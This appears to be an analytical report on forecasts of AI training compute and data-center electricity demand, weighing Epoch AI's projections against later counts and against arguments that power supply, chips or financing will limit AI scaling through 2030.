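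This does not refute the forecast, because Kaplan was describing most of one company's models and the forecast is for the largest run in the world. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks, so the gap can't be explained by a large second stage that was left out. In reply, the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may still be above 10^26. Nesov guesses 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0 and about 1.5 × 10^27 for the model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027. A 100-day run of that size on Blackwell chips would need roughly 460 MW, which is inside the forecast range. But this relies on a guess by one outsider, who has just cut earlier guesses substantially.

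Kaplan's remark about public estimates also applies to the past trend. Overestimating every model's compute by the same factor would not change the growth rate, but if the overestimates got worse as companies became more secretive, compute has grown more slowly than 4.2x. The 2.2x trend in power is less affected because it comes from information about the hardware.

The size of a finished model's training run has also become a worse guide to how much electricity its developer uses. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pre-training, when a model learns from a large body of text, once took 90–99% of training compute. Developers now also use a lot of computation to generate artificial training data or to train a smaller model on a larger one's output, and official counts often omit this computation. Total spending on computing shows none of the restraint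 in Kaplan's figure. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Companies can also afford more than they could in 2025. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, estimate that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Higher revenue makes cost less likely to stop the growth in compute soon, but the estimate doesn't show how much of the money will go into any one training run.

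### The forecast for all AI data centers

For AI as a whole, Epoch AI started from 10 GW worldwide in 2025 and assumed that half was in the United States. The US share is uncertain, since the country had 75% of the computing power in a dataset of AI supercomputers but accounted for 45% of the electricity used by all data centers. Epoch AI then applied four estimates of growth.

| Method | Growth per year | World, 2030 | US, 2030 |
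| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips installed | 64% | 120 GW | 60 GW |
| Chip production | 70% | 140 GW | 70 GW |
| Investment, 2025 growth continues | 40% | 100 GW | 50 GW |
| Investment, Bloomberg Intelligence forecast | 5% | 60 GW | 30 GW |

The installed-chip method divides the growth in the computing power of Nvidia's chips, 2.3x a year, by 1.4 to account for better efficiency. The production method uses an estimate of how fast manufacturers could increase their output of AI chips, so it assumes buyers want them all.

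The investment methods estimate power capacity from spending. Large technology companies planned to spend up to $371 billion on AI data centers in 2025. If half of that goes to chips at $30,000 to $40,000 each, it buys around 5 million B200s. Each needs close to 2,000 W with overhead, for a total of 10 GW. Computation per dollar and computation per watt improve at similar rates with newer chips, so Epoch AI assumes that a dollar will keep buying about the same amount of power capacity. The growth rates in these two rows apply to annual spending, and therefore to the capacity added each year, so even 5% growth leads to 60 GW.

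The low investment scenario, in which spending reaches $525 billion in 2032, has already proved too low. Epoch AI expected spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026. The 40% scenario was also too low, since spending by the largest cloud companies grew about 70% in 2025.

### How the total compares with later counts

Five months after the white paper, Epoch AI's count of chips sold by the end of 2025 came to 30 GW, three times the white paper's starting figure of 10 GW. Since computing power tripled in 2025 and efficiency improves by 33–40% a year, power capacity must have slightly more than doubled, which implies about 13 to 14 GW at the start of the year. Of the 20 GW difference, roughly 16 to 17 GW is growth during 2025, and 3 to 4 GW is a difference in method. The newer count covers more chip designers, and its allowance for overhead is about 17% larger.

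Some of the chips counted in the 30 GW were not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were operating at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. Scaling the 30 GW in proportion gives 24 GW or 18 GW. The actual figure is probably somewhat higher, because the newest chips, which are the ones still being installed, use less power for the same computation.

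The forecast still looks too low. At 64–70% growth a year, 10 GW would become 16 or 17 GW by the end of 2025 and 27 to 29 GW by the end of 2026. The rough current estimate is 44 GW, and most of its interval of 26 to 68 GW is above those figures. From 30 GW, the total would pass 100 GW by the beginning of 2030 if growth averaged only 35% a year. Four more years of 64–70% growth would bring it to between 220 and 250 GW.

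EPRI has also raised its forecasts. In 2026 it projected that data centers of all kinds will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 9.1% in its highest scenario in May 2024. Epoch AI's 50 GW is consistent with the new range. At an average draw of 60–80% of capacity, 50 GW uses 260 to 350 terawatt-hours a year, or about 7–9% of the roughly 4,000 that the country consumed in 2023. Data centers used 4.4% in 2023, mostly for purposes other than AI. Adding that share gives 11–13%, though the percentage would be lower if total US consumption grows by 2030, as it probably will.

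The white paper's own comparison, that AI could exceed 5% of US generating capacity, sounds smaller because it uses the total capacity of the country's power plants, about 1,300 GW, rather than their average output, around 460 GW.

### Training, experiments and inference

In 2025 Epoch AI thought that the power used for AI was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. The evidence comes from a few companies and mixes figures for spending, energy and power.

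| Company | Training | Experiments | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, projected spending for 2024 | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| Google, energy, published in 2022 | 40% | Not separate | 60% |
| Facebook, power, published in 2022 | 20% | 10% | 70% |

The Google and Facebook figures predate ChatGPT. OpenAI's 17% is an accounting charge for research computing, so it may not match the electricity that experiments used. By 2025, about half of OpenAI's computing went to inference.

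There is also a theoretical argument for a roughly equal split between training and inference. A developer can improve its answers by training a better model or by running the existing model for longer. If increasing one by a given percentage reduces the need for the other by a similar percentage, the developer saves money by cutting whichever is larger until the two are about equal. Real companies may be far from this balance. Inference's share would rise if the use of agents surged or the growth of training runs slowed.

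The split can also be used to check whether the two forecasts are consistent. Epoch AI separately forecast that all training in 2030 could use about five times as much compute as the largest single run. Very roughly, then, a largest run of 4 GW implies 20 GW for all training, and one of 16 GW implies 80 GW. If training takes a third of AI's power, the 4 GW run fits easily within a world total of 100 GW, but the 16 GW run requires a total of about 240 GW. The top of the training forecast is therefore plausible only if the worldwide total is far above the white paper's figure. Based on the later counts, that could happen, but only if growth stays at 64–70% a year.

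In all these forecasts, the power needed for the largest training run grows faster than the power needed for AI as a whole, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI makes a similar point about companies. OpenAI has projected that its capacity will reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and grow a third faster than the total each year, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they can only grow as fast as the world can build chips, data centers and power supplies.

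## Whether electricity supply will limit AI scaling

Epoch AI's August 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of several possible limits would allow. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Training compute would reach roughly that level by then if it grew 4x a year.

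| Limit | Largest feasible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| AI chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency limits scaling because each training step must finish before the next can start, and adding chips can't remove that delay. The ranges are wide and overlap, but Epoch AI thought power would probably be the first constraint, followed by chips.

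### The 2024 estimate of demand and supply

The demand estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Epoch AI allowed 1,700 W per chip at the time, for a total of 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. The larger run would therefore need a little over 200 times Llama's 27 MW, or about 6 GW, which is near the bottom of the 4 to 16 GW that Epoch AI forecast a year later.

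Epoch AI estimated that all US data centers had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024 and assumed growth of 15% a year, which gives 90 GW by 2030. Uses other than AI would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of the AI capacity and devote 80% of its share to one training run. That is 26% of 30 GW, or about 8 GW, which is enough for the 6 GW run.

The 30 GW estimate has a range of 2 to 45 GW, mainly because it is the difference between two larger, uncertain numbers. If US data centers grew 10% a year instead of 15%, they would reach 71 GW and leave 11 GW for AI. At 20%, they would reach 119 GW and leave 59 GW.

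The report's estimate of US AI capacity now looks too low, and its estimate of the largest developer's share looks too high. If half of the world's roughly 44 GW of AI capacity is in the United States, the country already has about 22 GW, most of what the report allowed for 2030. But no developer seems to have close to a third of that capacity. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If the largest developer has 10% and puts 80% of that into one run, a 6 GW run would require 75 GW of AI capacity. Ostrovsky projects that US AI data centers could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues, which would again allow a run of 8 GW.

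The 2024 report also estimated the cost of building new power plants for AI. It priced a gas plant with carbon capture at $2,500 per kilowatt, or about $4,000 for each H100, and added $2,000 per H100 for running the plant. The $6,000 total is 20% of the chip's $30,000 price. Epoch AI then assumed that by 2030 a dollar would buy 8 times as much computing speed, and that each unit of computing speed would need a quarter of the power. Each dollar of chips would therefore need twice as much power, which would raise the cost of power to 40% of the cost of chips.

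This calculation is pessimistic. An ordinary gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt and is cheaper to run, and using one instead lowers the 40% figure to about 17%. Epoch AI's 2025 white paper also assumed that a dollar of chips would keep needing about the same amount of power, and that assumption would halve either figure.

Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint on AI scaling because of long delays in expanding supply, not because of money. Building transmission lines takes about 10 years, new power plants were waiting an average of five years to connect to the grid, and transformers could take two years to arrive. Epoch AI therefore assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting, however much AI companies were willing to spend.

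### Spreading one training run over many sites

A 6 GW run would be especially hard to power at a single location. According to the 2024 report, sites of 2 to 5 GW were feasible by 2030, but anything above 10 GW was unlikely because 10 GW was close to the projected total for all data centers in Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the country. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* described an example in which a company avoids this problem by building 23 smaller data centers and training one model across all of them.

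Each data center would be near an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. Many such plants run only when demand peaks. The Rock Springs plant in Maryland, for example, generates about 2% of its maximum annual output. The 23 sites lie between Illinois, Philadelphia and Georgia, and together they could supply 10 GW, enough to run about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Those chips could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days.

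Every site keeps a copy of the model. In each training step, the sites divide a large batch of text among themselves, and each calculates how the model's parameters should change to fit its portion. The sites then exchange and combine these results and make the same update to every copy. This method, called data parallelism, works over long distances only if the exchange is quick compared with the calculation.

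In Epoch AI's example, a model with 72 trillion parameters trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. That takes about 1.8 million steps, or 4.8 seconds per step in a 100-day run. Epoch AI allowed 250 milliseconds per step for exchanging data across the network, which would lengthen the run by at most 5 days. Light in a fiber-optic cable covers the network's 4,800 km in 24 milliseconds, but sending the data takes much longer. Keeping the total to about 220 milliseconds requires links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA.

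Such a network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for switches. Building the data centers would cost around $90 billion and filling them with servers another $150 billion, so the network adds less than 1% to construction costs.

The weakest assumption is the batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, which is extrapolated from published experiments. The largest batch DeepSeek used for V3 was 63 million tokens. With batches that small, each step would take about 0.27 seconds, and a 0.22-second exchange could lengthen the run by as much as 80%. DeepSeek trained on far less data, and larger datasets allow larger batches, so the actual slowdown should be much smaller. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested multi-site training on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 km apart, but nobody has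 publicly tried anything close to 23 sites and 10 GW.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large sites as long as they can get enough power for them. Long-distance links add points of failure and make the software more complicated. A company would also have to deal with many permitting authorities, for the buildings and for fiber that crosses state lines. A single site can also run any training method, including future ones that may need much more communication.

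Developers have behaved as Epoch AI expected. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Three more doublings would raise the record from Colossus 2's 1.25 GW to 10 GW by mid-2029. The highest-capacity long-distance transmission corridors in the United States carry only 6 to 7 GW, so by then companies would need either very large power plants on site or some version of the distributed design.

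### Why Epoch AI became less worried about power

In the December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. In a July 2026 overview, Ostrovsky gives the reasons for Epoch AI's current view and answers "Probably" to the question of whether US power supply will keep up with data centers.

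The main reason is that AI companies are willing to pay more for electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a typical site with 1 GW of IT power costs about $8.5 billion a year. Energy accounts for about $590 million of that, or 7%, at the model's electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, so doubling the price would raise the site's annual costs by only 7%. Delay is far more expensive. *综述丨美国人工智能建设遭遇电力瓶颈* (Liu, 2026), published by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, cites an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that opening a 1 GW data center a quarter late loses about $10 billion in revenue. Huang sells the chips and has an interest in urgency, but even a tenth of that figure would exceed the site's annual electricity bill.

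Ostrovsky also argues that US generation stayed flat for decades because demand did, noting that inflation-adjusted electricity prices have barely changed since the early 2000s. The stable prices show that the country wasn't short of power in that period. They are weaker evidence that utilities and manufacturers can expand quickly now, since they have had little recent practice at it.

Ostrovsky considers gas the quickest source, citing a 140 MW data center that xAI brought online in 122 days. Solar power should also contribute a lot, though batteries can cover only a few hours without sun. Flexible demand could contribute more than either, because the grid has enough plants to meet a few extreme peaks and some of them are idle most of the time. A Duke University study by Norris and colleagues found that the grid could support 76 GW of new data centers if they cut their annual use by 0.25%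 at the times of highest demand, the equivalent of shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky concedes that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

This view differs less from the 2024 report than the newsletter's title suggests. Epoch AI already thought in 2024 that there would be enough power for training to grow on trend until 2030, and that new plants were affordable. But it assumed then that supply couldn't exceed utilities' forecasts, and it now expects companies that can't get enough power from the grid to find it some other way.

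### The case that power is the main limit

Many analysts disagree. In *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls electricity the most acutely binding constraint on US AI. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) reports a warning from Goldman Sachs that the grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck. AI companies have complained too. Anthropic has said that US AI will need at least 50 GW by 2028 and that the country's energy system isn't equipped for such rapid growth. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy.

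Liu reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that US data centers will create 97 GW of demand by 2028 and that supply will fall 70 GW short, or 33 GW short after counting gas, fuel cells and nuclear power at the sites. A 33 GW shortfall would still leave 64 GW with power, about twice what the 2024 report allowed for AI in 2030, although Morgan Stanley's figure covers data centers of all kinds. So companies can fall well short of their plans and still keep up with Epoch AI's forecast.

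Connecting to the grid is slow. Epoch AI's study of distributed training found that requests for 200 MW or more took over 55 months. SemiAnalysis estimates that companies have asked US utilities and grid operators for roughly a terawatt, more than twice the country's average output, so most of those projects can't be built soon. Every large request requires an engineering study, and in some places the grid changes so quickly that a study is out of date before it is finished. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* reports that PJM, the largest US grid, could not buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to meet projected demand. The magazine considers the choice between gas, nuclear and solar a distraction from the harder problem of delivering power where people need it.

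Epoch AI responds that data centers can avoid the queue by generating power on site or by being built near plants with spare capacity. In October 2025 it described on-site power as mostly a stopgap and knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of it. That has changed quickly. Latitude Media describes a site in Shackelford County, Texas, that is expected to run entirely off-grid, using up to 1.4 GW of gas generators. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) agree with the critics that the grid can't add capacity fast enough, but they expect on-site power to supply more than half of the data centers added each year by 2028. By September 2026, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, had counted 75 GW of firm orders for on-site power equipment.

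However, generators that have been ordered may not arrive for years. Manufacturers of large gas turbines such as GE Vernova have order books that extend into 2028–2030, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*, and Ostrovsky's overview doesn't address this problem. Companies are using substitutes. Liu reports that in Mississippi, xAI has installed eight generators made from old aircraft engines. An analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy comments that speed matters more than cost or efficiency, as one would expect from Epoch AI's argument about willingness to pay.

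The replies on solar power and flexible demand are less convincing. Ostrovsky doesn't discuss federal policy, but *Is The US Headed Toward An Electricity Crisis Of Its Own Making?* (Spector, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has blocked renewable projects and helped to end federal tax credits for wind and solar. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* points out that no framework rewards large users for cutting their demand when power is scarce. Faster connection would be an obvious reward, but the 76 GW is mostly theoretical until utilities offer it and trust data centers to switch off.

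Local opposition is the hardest obstacle to overcome with money. 404 Media reports that people have begun to fight data centers because they expect higher electricity bills. There is some evidence for that concern in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, where an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices to data centers. Some observers blame poor demand forecasts instead, and prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centers. People also object to on-site gas power, as in Memphis, where nitrogen dioxide levels spiked near xAI's turbines. In New Mexico, regulators blocked a gas pipeline for a large data center, and in September 2026 Oracle notified the developer that it would delay its payments if the project isn't running on time in 2028. Epoch AI's only response is from 2024, when it suggested that strong government support for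 AI might overcome political constraints.

### Whether power, chips or money binds first

Large sites have continued to open. Stargate Abilene had 240 MW in October 2025, when Epoch AI published its study of distributed training, and 824 MW of IT power in November 2026. In April, Epoch AI found six more US Stargate sites under active construction and projected more than 9 GW for the whole program by 2029. But completed sites reflect the power supply of a few years earlier. SemiAnalysis notes that the large data centers that opened in 2024 and 2025 had secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush. A shortage that began in 2025 might not be visible until 2027 or 2028.

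Demand for computing appears to be outgrowing supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with a large open model. The low figure is for agents that work with very long inputs. It put potential demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second, growing about 10-fold a year, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figures are rough, partly because nobody knows how many tokens come from small, cheap models. Supply for agents has also grown faster than expected, increasing 4.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

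A shortage of computing could come from too little power, which would leave chips sitting in warehouses, or from too few chips, which would leave powered buildings empty. Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips are running can't show which is happening because it assumes that chips take three or six months to install.

Chip production has done better than the 2024 report required. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI calculated that one company could get that many only if the world made about 100 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million during 2027.

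Money looks like the least immediate limit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's chips and $15.2 billion for five sites with 1.43 GW of IT capacity. Google and the chip company Broadcom promised to cover some of the losses if the tenants stopped paying, which made most of the chip loans cheaper. Lenders still provided $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest. The example may not apply to smaller companies. The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck in its introduction to a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda.

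According to the same financing study, Anthropic's partner Fluidstack works with several developers because few sites already have a large power connection and permits, and no single company has enough such sites. The wait for power therefore seems more likely than chips or money to determine when a new US project opens.

That is a weaker claim than saying power will cap AI's growth. The largest cloud companies are on trend to invest $770 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). At Huang's estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt, that would buy about 15 GW if all of it went to AI. The 75 GW of on-site equipment on order would power five years of purchases at that rate. If manufacturers deliver it on time, the industry should have enough power until 2030 to use the chips it can afford.

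Epoch AI's case is much weaker after 2030. In *AI is going to run out of power* (2026), the former UK energy official Kirsten Horton points out that growing from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030, and then at the same pace, would bring US AI data centers to 500 GW by 2035. They would need more electricity than all US customers buy today. The country would have to add an average of 90 GW a year, compared with 25 GW a year at the height of its gas boom, from 2000 to 2010. Epoch AI itself said in its 2024 report that going far beyond 100 GW would take an unprecedented effort. Horton argues that because transmission lines take a decade to build, companies that want that much power in the 2030s would have to start investing much more now.
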